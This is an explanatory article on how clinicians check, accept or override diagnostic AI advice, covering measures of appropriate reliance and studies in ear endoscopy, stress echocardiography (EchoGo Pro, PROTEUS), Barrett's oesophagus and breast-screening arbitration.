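# Checking and contesting AI advice: what clinicians and other professionals do when a decision-support system disagrees with them

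## What it means to check or contest AI advice

AI decision support is software that gives a professional a diagnosis, risk score or recommendation about a case and leaves the decision to that person. In hospitals, it flags possible lung cancers on X-rays and warns that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Child protection agencies, lenders and employers use similar scores. AHRQ, the US government's Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes the clinician as the "final filter", who accepts, rejects or revises the output, often with little insight into how the software produced it. The case for using imperfect software in medicine depends largely on this review, but AHRQ warns that people do not always review AI output effectively or consistently.

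A radiologist reads a chest X-ray and sees nothing suspicious, but the software marks a spot in the left lung as a possible tumour. If the spot is a tumour, following the mark catches a cancer the radiologist missed, and rejecting it leaves the cancer untreated. If the spot is an old scar, following the mark sends a healthy patient for more scans and perhaps a biopsy, and rejecting it spares them. Every disagreement between a professional and a system ends in one of these four ways, with right or wrong advice either followed or rejected. Following wrong advice is called over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is called under-reliance. An override is any final decision against the advice, whether or not it turns out well.

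Automation bias, a term the European Union's AI Act also uses, is the tendency to give an automated suggestion more weight than it deserves, either by following it when it is wrong or by missing what it did not flag. AHRQ links it to time pressure and heavy workload, which hospitals often adopt the software to relieve. Overreliance is an event in a particular case, and it can happen without any bias. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, imagine a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. Deferring to that AI is sensible, but scoring by outcomes would count it as overreliance whenever the AI errs. They prefer to judge the strategy by whether the person had reason to expect the AI to do better. This seems right for assigning blame, but outcomes remain the practical measure for counting errors across many cases, because an experimenter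 who knows the correct answers can observe them.

### Measuring both errors

To separate the two errors, a researcher has to know what the person thought before the advice arrived. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore had people judge each case alone, then showed them the advice and let them revise. From the results they compute two ratios:

- Relative AI reliance: among cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share in which the person ended up right.
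- Relative self-reliance: among cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person stayed right.

Both measures run from 0 to 1, and a score of 1 on both means that every such disagreement ended correctly. They exclude cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, because an unchanged answer doesn't show whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves. An older method compares only the final decision with the advice, so it counts a doctor's mistake as overreliance even if the doctor would have made it anyway. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) calls this method the traditional view. Of the 22 experiments it reviews, 10 take the traditional view and 10 use Schemmer's approach. Twenty of the 22 tested lay people or crowd workers, so there is much less evidence on professionals than the size of the literature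 suggests.

Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on 200 people who had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, with AI advice that the researchers had arranged to be wrong half the time. Without explanations, participants corrected 29.6% of their initial errors when the advice was right and kept 71.9% of their correct judgements when it was wrong. Another group, who also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the AI, corrected 38.9% of their errors and kept 69.5% of their correct judgements. The difference in corrected errors was right at the conventional threshold of statistical significance, and the difference in correct judgements kept was well within chance. Final accuracy was below 57% in both groups, where guessing would give 50%.

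Reporting only one of these ratios can make an aid look better or worse than it is, because an aid can improve one ratio while worsening the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), example-based explanations raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations that listed influential features, but lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation.

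### What a disagreement is worth

Suppose a doctor and an AI each answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a bone is broken, in 100 cases. The doctor is right in 80 and the AI in 85, and their errors are independent, meaning the doctor does no worse on the cases the AI gets wrong than on any others. Both are right in 68 cases (0.80 × 0.85) and both are wrong in 3 (0.20 × 0.15). They disagree in the other 29, and the AI is right in 17 of those and the doctor in 12.

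A doctor who always keeps their own view gets 80 of the 100 cases right, one who always defers to the AI gets 85, and one who settles every disagreement correctly gets 97. In the remaining three, the doctor and the AI give the same wrong answer, so nothing prompts a second look. Schemmer's ratios determine the results in between. If *a* is the share of the doctor's initial errors corrected when the AI is right, and *k* is the share of correct judgements kept when the AI is wrong, the doctor gets 68 + 17*a* + 12*k* cases right.

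A doctor who follows the AI in a fixed share of disagreements, with no sense of when it is wrong, will be right in between 80 and 85 percent of cases. The doctor can beat 85 percent only if most of their overrides are right. This is hard because the doctor is wrong in 17 disagreements for every 12 in which they are right. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) prove more generally that if the AI is more accurate than the person and the person leaves agreed answers alone, the pair outperforms both the person and the AI exactly when most overrides are correct.

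Campagner and colleagues also re-examined seven clinical studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice. In three, the clinician and AI together did better than either alone. The paper attributes the other four results to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI makes clinicians less willing to step in. Its own counts fit this explanation poorly, because the clinicians in all four studies overrode the AI in most disagreements. In the knee MRI study, radiologists overrode it in 440 of 507 disagreements but could not tell when they should, since 238 of those overrides were wrong and 202 were right.

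Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, found a similar reluctance to change answers in ten datasets with over 41,000 human judgements, on tasks from skin cancer diagnosis to spotting deepfakes. People disagreed with the AI in about a third of cases. They adopted correct advice only 34% of the time and rejected wrong advice 80% of the time. At those rates, the doctor in the worked example reaches about 83, which is better than working alone but worse than always deferring. Berger and colleagues propose replacing advice with separate judgements by a person and an AI. If the two differ, another person who has seen neither answer breaks the tie. This beat AI advice by 4.45 percentage points on average, but required the additional person in between 22% and 49% of cases, depending on the task.

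This arithmetic assumed independent errors, but real errors tend to cluster, since a blurred image, for example, is hard for everybody. If the doctor still gets 80 cases right and the AI 85, but both are wrong in 10 cases instead of 3, disagreements fall from 29 to 15 and the best attainable score falls from 97 to 90. If every AI error falls on a case the doctor also gets wrong, only 5 disagreements remain and the AI is right in all of them, so careful checking cannot beat simply deferring to the AI. There is a trace of this clustering in Berger and colleagues' data. When the AI wrongly contradicted the first person, a tie-breaker who had not seen the AI's answer made the same mistake as the AI more often than not, and was right in only 47% of such cases.

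Correlated errors also make it harder to know whether to use the advice. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) models a person and an AI who each get a noisy reading of the truth. The person knows how noisy their own reading is, but has only a lower bound on how closely the AI's reading tracks the truth. If the two errors are unrelated, or tend to point in opposite directions, giving some positive weight to the AI's reading is guaranteed to beat ignoring it. If the errors tend to point the same way, the guarantee holds only if γ < δ × *n*, where γ is the largest plausible covariance between the two errors, δ is the smallest plausible covariance between the AI's reading and the truth, and *n* is the share of the variation in the person's own readings that is noise. So the more the errors overlap, the more closely the AI must track the truth, or the noisier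 the person's own readings must be, before the advice is guaranteed to help. In forecasting and social science data, Byun and Wilder found that the errors of people and of large language models (LLMs, the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) did overlap. Prompting the models to look for factors that others might have missed reduced the overlap but did not reliably remove it.

### Thirteen clinicians and 499 disagreements

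*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026), a study from Seoul, shows the four outcomes in a clinical task where users could check the advice only against the image. Thirteen clinicians classified 100 endoscope images of the eardrum as chronic otitis media (here, a visible perforation), otitis media with effusion (fluid behind the eardrum) or neither. Three months later they read the same images in a new order, with the AI's diagnosis displayed. They saw no confidence score or heat map (a coloured overlay that marks which parts of an image most influenced a model). The AI alone classified 95% of the images correctly.

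| Group | Right before advice | First diagnosis differed from AI | Accepted the advice | Right after accepting | Right after rejecting | Right with AI, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Otology professors (3) | 78.7% | 76 of 300 | 50 (66%) | 48 of 50 | 11 of 26 | 89.7% |
| Senior residents (5) | 65.0% | 187 of 500 | 157 (84%) | 152 of 157 | 14 of 30 | 93.8% |
| Junior residents (5) | 54.4% | 236 of 500 | 188 (80%) | 179 of 188 | 8 of 48 | 86.6% |
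| All | 64.1% | 499 of 1,300 | 395 (79%) | 379 of 395 | 33 of 104 | 90.1% |

Clinicians followed the advice in 395 of the 499 disagreements, and it was right in 379 of those and wrong in 16. They rejected it in the other 104. In 33 of these, the advice was wrong and the clinician got the diagnosis right. In the remaining 71, the clinician got the diagnosis wrong, and in most of them the advice had been right. In a few, clinician and AI were wrong in different ways, which was possible because the question had three answers. Under-reliance (rejecting right advice) was therefore several times as common as overreliance (following wrong advice), even though these clinicians accepted four recommendations in five. In every group, most overrides were wrong and final accuracy was below the AI's 95%.

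The professors were the most sceptical of the AI, but they were not clearly better at judging when to reject its advice. They were right in 42% of their 26 rejections, compared with 47% of 30 for senior residents and 17% of 48 for junior residents. With so few rejections, only the junior residents' rate is clearly different from the others. How often clinicians disagreed with the AI differed more by seniority, from a quarter of images among professors to nearly half among junior residents.

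The published counts also allow a rough reconstruction of Schemmer's two ratios. The clinicians corrected about 85% of their initial errors when the advice was right, and kept roughly 70% of their correct diagnoses when it was wrong. The first figure is far above the 34% that Berger and colleagues report. Part of the difference must be because the AI was much more accurate than these clinicians. Timing may also explain some of it, since the clinicians saw the advice three months after making their own diagnoses and had no fresh answer to defend.

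That interval also makes it harder to count the harm done by AI advice. Forty-six diagnoses were right in the first session and wrong in the second, but trust in wrong advice could have spoilt at most 13 of them. In the other 33, the first diagnosis had matched the AI's, so following the advice would have kept it right. Yi and colleagues attribute these 33 errors to readers varying from one session to the next. Similar errors appear in the seven studies of Campagner and colleagues, where 278 judgements ended up wrong although clinician and AI had both been right, under 2% of all such cases. In the ear study it was about 4%. Readers must also have changed some wrong diagnoses to right ones by the same variation, so some of the 384 errors that clinicians corrected in the second session would probably have gone away on a second look without any AI. There is no way to tell how many from this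 study, because everyone read without advice first.

The images were also easier than those seen in a clinic, because two otologists had labelled them independently and the researchers discarded every image on which they disagreed. No other test confirmed the labels. The clinicians spent a median of 3 seconds on each image in both sessions, which suggests they did little checking.

### What would make advice checkable

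Providers offer various things alongside the bare advice to help a user judge it. "Verification aid" covers all of them.

| Verification aid | What the user receives | What it may help to check |
|---|---|---|
| Heat map or list of influential factors | The parts of the image or record that most affected the output | Whether the model responded to something relevant |
| Written explanation | The findings and inferences said to lead to the answer | Whether the stated facts fit the patient and the reasoning holds |
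| Confidence score | A number for how certain the model is | Which advice deserves a closer look |
| Similar past cases | Earlier cases with known diagnoses | Whether this case really resembles them |
| Underlying evidence | The documents or test results behind the advice | Whether they support the answer |
| Instructions for use | The system's purpose, required inputs, measured performance and known failures | Whether the system suits this case at all |

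People seem to prefer source evidence when they can choose what to consult. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 crowd workers an AI fact-checker with a certainty score and source texts they could open with a click. Some also got a written explanation. Participants overwhelmingly named the source texts as the most useful information, whether the AI was right or wrong, but those with a written explanation opened the texts less often. Since everyone had access to the texts, the experiment cannot show whether the texts improved decisions.

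Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer with less effort than solving the case alone. They illustrate this with a maze, where the question is whether any path leads from the entrance to the exit. Finding a path can take a long search, but if the AI answers yes and draws one, anyone can trace it in seconds and see whether it runs through a wall. Without the drawing, the user must either trust the answer or solve the maze without the AI's help. The drawing can confirm the answer but not refute it, because another path may exist even if the drawn one hits a wall.

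If the user of the puzzle instead has to find which of three exits is closest, a drawing of a correct path to one of them proves little. Fok and Weld conjecture that the user would need to see the shortest path to all three. Much of diagnosis is more like this version, because a list of findings that fit pneumonia does not show a doctor how well the same findings would fit heart failure.

Most explanations, they argue, describe what influenced the model but don't check whether its answer is right. An explanation may show a credible reason for a wrong answer and so reassure the user when it should not. It may also show a bad reason for a right answer, and a user who notices then either rejects a correct diagnosis or has to start again from nothing. They accept that an explanation can expose a gross fault. If a lung cancer model highlights something outside the lung, for example, the radiologist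 has good grounds for suspicion.

Fok and Weld tabulate 29 earlier experimental tasks as evidence. In five, the explanation allowed verification, and in all five the person and AI together beat either alone. In three others the pair also beat both members, but the AI's answer and a confidence score were enough to achieve this without the explanation. In the remaining 21, the pair did not beat both members. However, Fok and Weld decided which explanations counted as verifiable after the results had been published. A newer experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), also supports their argument. Adding written explanations raised the rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but their effect on how often people followed right advice was not measurably different from their effect on how often people followed wrong advice.

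Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, argue that an explanation does not have to verify anything. They begin with a theorem that an ideal reasoner who already had the case data and the model's output would learn nothing new from an explanation, because software computes it from those two things. If explanations help real people, it must be because people fail to extract everything from the information they have, and an explanation can correct that without showing whether the model's answer is right. For example, a statement that the model is often wrong, repeated for every patient, verifies nothing about a particular patient, but it may rightly lead a doctor to return to their own reading of the scan.

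Guo and colleagues reanalysed two earlier experiments. When people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, which they do badly on their own, highlighting influential words raised accuracy by 10 percentage points. When people judged the sentiment of product reviews, explanations added little information that they had not already used, and no type of explanation changed accuracy by more than about 2 points. These results fit the account Guo and colleagues give. The account is harder to reconcile with another result, that highlighting random words raised accuracy on the fake reviews by 7 points. Random highlights add no useful information, so perhaps any highlighting made people follow a fairly accurate model more often, which is the effect Fok and Weld warn about.

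The disagreement is partly about what counts as helping. Guo and colleagues ask whether an explanation makes the person more accurate, while Fok and Weld ask whether the person and the AI together are more accurate than either alone. An aid that raised the doctor in the worked example from 80 correct cases to 84 would meet the first standard but not the second.

Fok and Weld's argument is best treated as a hypothesis, which trials can test using Schemmer's ratios. An aid that makes advice easy to check should raise both ratios, by helping people adopt correct advice and resist wrong advice. An aid that only makes advice more persuasive should raise the first ratio and lower the second. If an aid raised both without giving users a practical way to check the answer, that would support Guo and colleagues' position.

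## Heart ultrasound: cardiologists and an unexplained risk report

EchoGo Pro, a program that reads heart ultrasounds, returns one of two ratings and gives no reasons. A large randomised trial of the software in UK hospitals provides good evidence on how often cardiologists disagree with it, but there is much less evidence on which was right.

The system analyses stress echocardiograms. A clinician records ultrasound images of the heart at rest, then again while exercise or a drug makes it work harder. If a coronary artery is badly narrowed, the part of the heart wall it supplies gets too little blood under stress and moves less than it should. Clinicians judge this movement by eye. The European Society of Cardiology (ESC, 2024) puts their accuracy between 60% and 94%, depending on the reader's expertise and image quality. A worrying scan may lead to coronary angiography, an invasive test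 in which doctors inject dye into the arteries to see any narrowing directly.

EchoGo Pro, made by the University of Oxford spin-out Ultromics, traces the inner wall of the heart's main pumping chamber, and the company's operators check the tracings. A model then uses the shape and movement of the tracings to rate the risk of severe coronary disease as high or low. Severe disease mainly means a narrowing of at least 70% in a major artery. According to the trial protocol by Woodward, Bajre and colleagues, *PROTEUS Study*, clinicians will receive this report within 15 to 20 minutes, or a rejection notice if the images are not good enough to analyse.

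The report gives no confidence level, according to Innolitics' *EchoGo Pro*, a copy of the summary for the product's 2020 clearance by the US Food and Drug Administration. The summary also rules out using the software to locate disease or to assess a mild or moderate shortage of blood, and warns against basing treatment on the rating alone. A cardiologist who doubts a rating can re-examine the images but cannot find out which part of the heart wall led to the rating.

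Early results were good. In the clearance study, the software detected 84.4% of severe disease and correctly cleared 92.7% of patients without it. Clinicians who used it became more accurate, and their readings matched one another's more closely.

### The PROTEUS trial

PROTEUS tested whether the report helped clinicians choose the right patients for angiography. Between November 2021 and June 2023, twenty UK hospitals randomly assigned 2,341 patients either to standard care or to care in which the clinician also received the report. Ultromics sponsored the trial. Six months later, cardiologists reviewed the records of the 2,213 patients who had completed follow-up. They counted a referral as correct if the angiogram revealed disease that needed a stent or bypass surgery, and a decision not to refer as a miss if the patient then had a heart attack or died of heart disease.

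The primary endpoint was the AUROC of these referral decisions, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The trial aimed to show non-inferiority, meaning that decisions made with the report scored at most 0.05 lower than decisions made without it. Medicom (2024), a publisher of conference reports, gives scores of 0.63 with the report and 0.55 without. The trial failed to show non-inferiority because the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.22 to 0.39, and its lower end had to stay above −0.05. It did not show that the report does harm either, because an interval this wide is compatible with a large benefit or a large loss.

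The counts behind the scores are small. According to ESC's figures, clinicians with the report referred 49 patients, 34 of them correctly, and missed 19. Clinicians without it referred 36 patients, 27 of them correctly, and missed 22. The group with the report found seven more patients who needed treatment and sent six more for an angiogram they did not need, but chance could account for both differences.

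In *PROTEUS*, Ross Upton, who founded Ultromics and led the trial, blames the low referral rate for the result. The trial's planners had expected clinicians to refer about 15% of patients. Upton puts the actual figure at about 8%, though the 85 referrals in the published result are under 4% of the patients followed up. Having few referrals widens the interval, but it does not by itself explain why both groups scored so close to guessing when the protocol had assumed a score of 0.95 in each.

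The result was more encouraging at hospitals that perform few stress echocardiograms, where the score was 0.58 with the report and 0.33 without it. But this comparison was exploratory, and the interval for the difference, −0.02 to 0.62, includes zero. A score of 0.33 is worse than guessing, probably because there were so few cases. ESC announced that AI had improved the decisions of less experienced clinicians, but the comparison grouped hospitals by number of scans and did not measure clinicians' experience. Upton more cautiously calls the finding hypothesis-generating.

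None of this shows what clinicians did with the report, which they could use at their discretion. The trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *PROTEUS* (2021), describes a plan to measure changes in their decisions by asking them.

### What 60% agreement means

In *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems*, Mahdavi, White and colleagues (2026) compared the two verdicts for 854 patients in the group whose clinicians were due to receive the report.

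| Clinician's reading | AI: high risk | AI: low risk | AI: scan rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | 38 | 77 | 38 | 153 |
| No disease | 36 | 474 | 181 | 691 |
| Inconclusive | 0 | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Total | 74 | 558 | 222 | 854 |

The clinician and the AI agreed on 512 patients (38 with disease and 474 without) and disagreed on 113. In 36 of the disagreements only the AI flagged disease, and in 77 only the clinician did. The software rejected another 222 scans, and in the last 7 cases the clinician could not decide while the AI rated the risk low.

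Mahdavi and colleagues report agreement of 60% (512 of 854). This figure understates how closely the two agreed, because it counts every rejected scan as a failure to agree. Among the 625 patients who had a definite verdict from both, agreement was 82% (512 of 625).

But 82% is misleading in the other direction. Most patients appeared healthy to both, and two readers who each call most patients healthy will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Among the 625, clinicians found disease in 115 (18.4%) and the AI in 74 (11.8%). If the two verdicts had nothing to do with each other, the expected agreement would be:

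- Both find disease: 0.184 × 0.118 = 0.022
- Neither finds disease: 0.816 × 0.882 = 0.719
- Total expected by chance: 0.741

Kappa is the agreement achieved beyond chance, divided by the most that could have been achieved beyond chance:

κ = (0.819 − 0.741) / (1 − 0.741) ≈ 0.30

Zero means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, so 0.30 is low. A program that rated every patient low risk would have agreed with the clinicians in 510 of the 625 cases, almost as often as EchoGo Pro did. Of the 151 cases in which EchoGo Pro or the clinicians flagged disease, both flagged only 38, about a quarter.

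For some of the 77 patients flagged only by the clinician, the clinician's reading and the system's rating may both have been correct. A positive reading meant that part of the heart wall moved abnormally under stress, which milder disease can cause, while a high-risk rating meant probable severe disease.

Disagreement was more common in sicker patients. From the published counts, clinician and AI disagreed on 28% of patients with known coronary disease and 16% of the rest. For diabetes the figures were 26% and 16%, and for high blood pressure 22% and 14%. Mahdavi and colleagues suggest that the software performs worse on these patients because it uses only images, while clinicians also know the medical history. The difference could also have a simpler cause. Nearly all the agreement was about healthy-looking scans, so any group with more disease will produce more disagreement, even if the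 software reads its scans equally well. These comparisons also took each condition separately, although many patients have several.

Clinicians found disease in 38 of the scans the software rejected, a quarter of all their positive readings, so those patients got no second opinion from the software. Clinicians themselves called only 10 scans in the whole group inconclusive.

### Who was right

Mahdavi and colleagues do not state whether clinicians recorded their readings before or after seeing the AI report. The protocol intended clinicians to use the report while interpreting the images, but that does not establish when they recorded their readings. If they did so afterwards, some of the 512 agreements may be cases where clinicians changed their reading to match the AI, and the 113 disagreements are only those that remained after they saw the report. If they recorded their readings first,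 the 113 are initial differences and the final decisions are unknown. Either way, nobody can calculate from these data how often clinicians adopted correct advice or rejected wrong advice.

The analysis also has no reference standard. The study's protocol, *Evaluating artificial intelligence-driven stress echocardiography analysis system (EASE study)* (2024), included a plan to link disagreements to patients' outcomes, but the 2026 paper reports no such link. According to the paper, counting a patient as positive whenever either verdict was positive would raise the number of positives from 153 to 189. Without outcomes, there is no way to tell how many of the extra 36 were ill.

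As a rough estimate, if the software performed as well in these hospitals as it had in the clearance study, 74 high-risk ratings among 625 patients would imply that about 37 patients had severe disease. About 31 of the ratings would be right and 43 would be false alarms, which would probably be most common among the 36 patients whose clinician saw nothing wrong. About six patients with severe disease would be rated low risk. On these assumptions, clinicians had good reason to doubt a high-risk rating that their own reading did not support, even though the software was fairly accurate.

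Clinicians who used EchoGo Pro tended to trust their own reading and treated patients according to it when the software disagreed. For *Patients', clinicians' and developers' perspectives and experiences of artificial intelligence*, Baillie, Stewart-Lord and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 of them at two English hospitals that had tried the software. The clinicians described patients whom it had rated low risk but whose later tests revealed serious coronary disease, including one who they thought had gone on to have bypass surgery. One clinician could not recall a case in which the software had flagged disease that the team had missed.

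This experience was bound to favour the clinicians. When a clinician suspects disease, the patient has further tests, which confirm the suspicion if it is correct. But if the clinician sees nothing and dismisses a high-risk rating, the patient may go home without a test that could show the rating was right. The mistake would come to light only if the patient later fell ill and someone told the clinician.

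### Another test or another doctor

In 2023, Mahdavi, White and colleagues (2025, preprint) also surveyed 61 UK consultant cardiologists about what they would do if an AI contradicted them. The questions concerned AI tools in general. The cardiologists said they would need to be, on average, 69% confident in their own diagnosis to disregard the AI and take no further action if they had diagnosed coronary disease and the AI had not, and 65% confident if only the AI had found disease.

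Whether these thresholds are sensible depends on the AI's accuracy, which the scenarios did not specify. Suppose a cardiologist is 69% sure, and an AI that is right 90% of the time disagrees. If their errors are independent, the chance that the cardiologist is right and the AI wrong is 0.69 × 0.10 = 0.069, and the chance of the reverse is 0.31 × 0.90 = 0.279. The cardiologist is then right in only about 20% of such disagreements. Under these simple assumptions, a cardiologist who disregards the AI will be right more often than not only if their own confidence exceeds its accuracy. In the first scenario, cardiologists with more confidence in AI set higher thresholds, by about 8 percentage points for each step on a five-point confidence scale. In the second scenario, the association was weaker and could have been due to chance.

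The cardiologists most often said they would order more tests. Others would ask a colleague or review the patient's records and earlier results. Few said they would do nothing. Some worried about needless treatment, and some about legal liability. The questions were hypothetical, and nobody observed these cardiologists handling a real disagreement. The clinicians whom Baillie and colleagues interviewed described real cases, in which they said they had mostly acted on their own reading.

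Still, the stated plan is reasonable for an unexplained rating, because it brings in information from outside the software. An angiogram is the strongest check, since it shows the narrowing itself. The patient's history adds information that EchoGo Pro does not receive, though it reveals more about general risk than about this scan. Having a colleague reread the same images is a weaker check, because the two readers' errors are likely to overlap, and it is weaker still if the colleague already knows what the AI and the first reader concluded. As a precaution, clinicians were asked under the PROTEUS protocol not to share the AI report with colleagues who might carry out later investigations, unless there was a clinical need.

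The report's late arrival made checking harder. Clinicians told Baillie and colleagues that it came 20 minutes or more after the scan. At one hospital, most of the patients interviewed remembered getting their result straight away, and many patients would have been on their way home by the time the report came.

Extra tests also cost money and carry some risk. Mahdavi and colleagues estimate that a rise of one percentage point in false positives across the UK's 61,000 stress echocardiograms a year would lead to about 610 unnecessary investigations, costing £1.4 million. At the same cost per investigation, following up every scan that only the AI flagged (36 of 854) would require roughly 2,600 investigations a year and cost about £6 million, although some would find real disease.

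### Barrett's oesophagus: the same question with known answers

A study of another organ provides information that the heart data lack. In Barrett's oesophagus, the lining of the gullet changes in a way that can lead to cancer, and doctors look for early tumours with a camera. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues, 2025) analysed the verdicts of 22 endoscopists on videos of the condition. Pathologists had examined tissue from every case, so the correct diagnosis was known. The AI marked suspicious areas with a coloured overlay. The counts below appear to come from the part of the study in which endoscopists judged each video alone and then again with the AI; the percentages are calculated from those counts.

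| | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts | 752 | 282 |
| Right without AI | 68% | 71% |
| Right with AI | 75% | 74% |
| AI alone right | 85% | 85% |
| Wrong at first, AI right: corrected | 70 of 183 (38%) | 16 of 57 (28%) |
| Right at first, AI wrong: kept | 37 of 52 (71%) | 13 of 18 (72%) |

Both groups left most of their mistakes uncorrected even when the AI was right. Experts corrected fewer than non-experts and were no better at resisting wrong advice, so their extra scepticism did not help them. The gap in corrections is small enough to be due to chance, and the number of experts is also uncertain. The paper reports four, but 282 verdicts would require at least six if each expert watched 48 videos this way.

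Roser and colleagues attribute the experts' behaviour to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to trust software over one's own expertise. Part of their evidence is that experts more often abandoned a correct diagnosis that the AI supported. This happened only 11 times, five of them among experts, and ordinary variation between viewings could explain it. In interviews, endoscopists who had rejected the AI could often say only that it "did not feel right".

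Blind trust in the AI would have raised the share of correct verdicts by about 11 percentage points. The AI was right and the endoscopist ended up wrong in about 16% of verdicts, while the endoscopist ended up right and the AI was wrong in another 5%. Roser and colleagues suggest a gain of about 16%, but that leaves out the correct verdicts that blind trust would have lost. Both estimates come from a set of videos in which just over half the cases had early cancer or precancerous changes, far more than an endoscopist would meet in routine practice.

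## Breast screening: an AI objection after the radiologist has decided

In many European breast screening programmes, two people read every mammogram (a breast X-ray), so there is already a routine for settling disagreements. In Germany, two radiologists judge the images independently. If either finds them suspicious, the two readers and a head radiologist discuss the case at a consensus conference. They recall the woman for further tests only if they still suspect cancer. British centres call this step arbitration. Some arbitrate only when the two readers disagree, while others review every proposed recall.

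These panels prevent many false alarms, but they also miss some cancers. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* examined interval cancers, which are found between screenings, in a Swiss programme from 2010 to 2019. Radiologists had discussed 26.1% of them at a consensus conference after the earlier screening, compared with about 10% of all cases. Roughly half of those women had further tests, which found no cancer, and the rest had no further tests.

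### How the safety net works

In the PRAIM study, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites. The 119 radiologists could choose, scan by scan, whether to use a program called Vara MG. It tags the least suspicious scans, about 57% of the total, as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it has a "safety net" that works as follows:

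1. The radiologist reads the scan without any marks from the software.
2. If the radiologist finds it suspicious, no alert appears and the case goes to the consensus conference as usual.
3. If the radiologist calls it normal, an alert appears and marks the suspicious region.
4. The radiologist looks again and either accepts the alert, which sends the case to the conference, or dismisses it.

| Stage (women screened with AI) | Scans | Share of the stage before |
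|---|---|---|
| Read with AI by at least one radiologist | 260,739 | |
| Suspicious enough to trigger the safety net | 3,959 | 1.5% |
| Called normal by the radiologist, so alert shown | 2,233 | 56% |
| Alert accepted | 1,077 | 48% |
| Woman recalled | 541 | 50% |
| Cancer diagnosed | 204 | 38% |

About 19% of accepted alerts led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with about 5% of all cases sent to a conference in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues write that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. This is certain only for cancers where the other radiologist had also called the scan normal. For 59% of the women in the AI group, only one of the two readers used the software, and the published counts do not show how often the other reader had already flagged the same scan.

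Radiologists also accepted many false alarms. Of the 1,077 alerts they accepted, 873 did not lead to a cancer diagnosis. The conference stopped 536 of these, and the other 337 women had further tests. Asking for the radiologist's judgement first therefore did not always stop radiologists from accepting wrong advice. But accepting a doubtful alert is reasonable when colleagues will discuss the case before deciding whether to recall the woman.

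### Dismissed alerts

Radiologists dismissed 1,156 alerts, just over half of those they saw. Nobody yet knows how many of the women in these cases had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues plan to find out from two to three years of follow-up. Until then, it is impossible to calculate how often radiologists changed their decision when the software correctly flagged a cancer they had missed.

Older scans allow a rough estimate of how many dismissed alerts in PRAIM were followed by a cancer diagnosis. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* tested software with the same two functions, normal tagging and a safety net. The 1% of scans with the highest safety-net scores included 147 interval cancers, and the highest 2% included 265. After excluding cancers found at screening, around 2% of the high-scoring scans belonged to women diagnosed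 before their next screening. At that rate, the dismissed alerts in PRAIM would include about 23 interval cancers. The true number could be lower if radiologists dismissed the least convincing alerts. Cancers found at the next screening would add to the total.

### How panels treat findings that only the AI flagged

The Stockholm study ScreenTrustCAD compared scans flagged only by an AI with scans flagged only by one radiologist. The consensus panels recalled a smaller share of the women flagged by the AI. Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* reports that 22% of the women recalled after an AI flag had cancer, compared with 3.4% of those recalled after one radiologist's flag. The panels may have demanded stronger evidence before acting on an AI flag. The researchers suspect that radiologists underestimate the AI, but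 they acknowledge in AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* that it may flag cancers with less obvious signs. The 22% figure covers only recalled women, so it does not show how many cancers the panels dismissed.

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, took old mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centres and replaced the second human reader's decision with the output of a Google AI tool. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, then arbitrated the cases as they would in normal practice. The researchers knew from 39 months of follow-up which women had later developed cancer.

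| Share of later cancers flagged | Two human readers | One human reader and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers, before arbitration | 15.4% | 32.4% |
| Interval cancers, after arbitration | 5.9% | 8.8% |
| Next-round cancers, before arbitration | 12.8% | 34.0% |
| Next-round cancers, after arbitration | 5.5% | 8.1% |

The AI could have brought many diagnoses forward, but arbitration removed most of this advantage. The pairs overruled the AI on 2,307 of the 3,124 healthy women it had flagged, and on 93 women who had cancer or later developed it. Of these 2,400 overrides, 96% were correct. But cancer is so rare in screening that this still meant losing one possible early diagnosis for every 25 false alarms avoided. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse a late diagnosis is than an unnecessary recall.

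Some of the 93 decisions were reasonable given what the AI displayed. The location of the cancer was known for 84 of the women. The AI had marked only the wrong places in 36 of them, so the readers were right to reject its marks even though these women had cancer. It had marked only the cancer in 24, and the cancer plus one or more healthy areas in another 20. The last four had more than one cancer, and the AI had found one and missed another. The readers saw boxes on the image but no score or explanation. Three quarters of the 93 women had earlier mammograms, which the AI did not analyse, and seeing no change since then may have reassured the readers.

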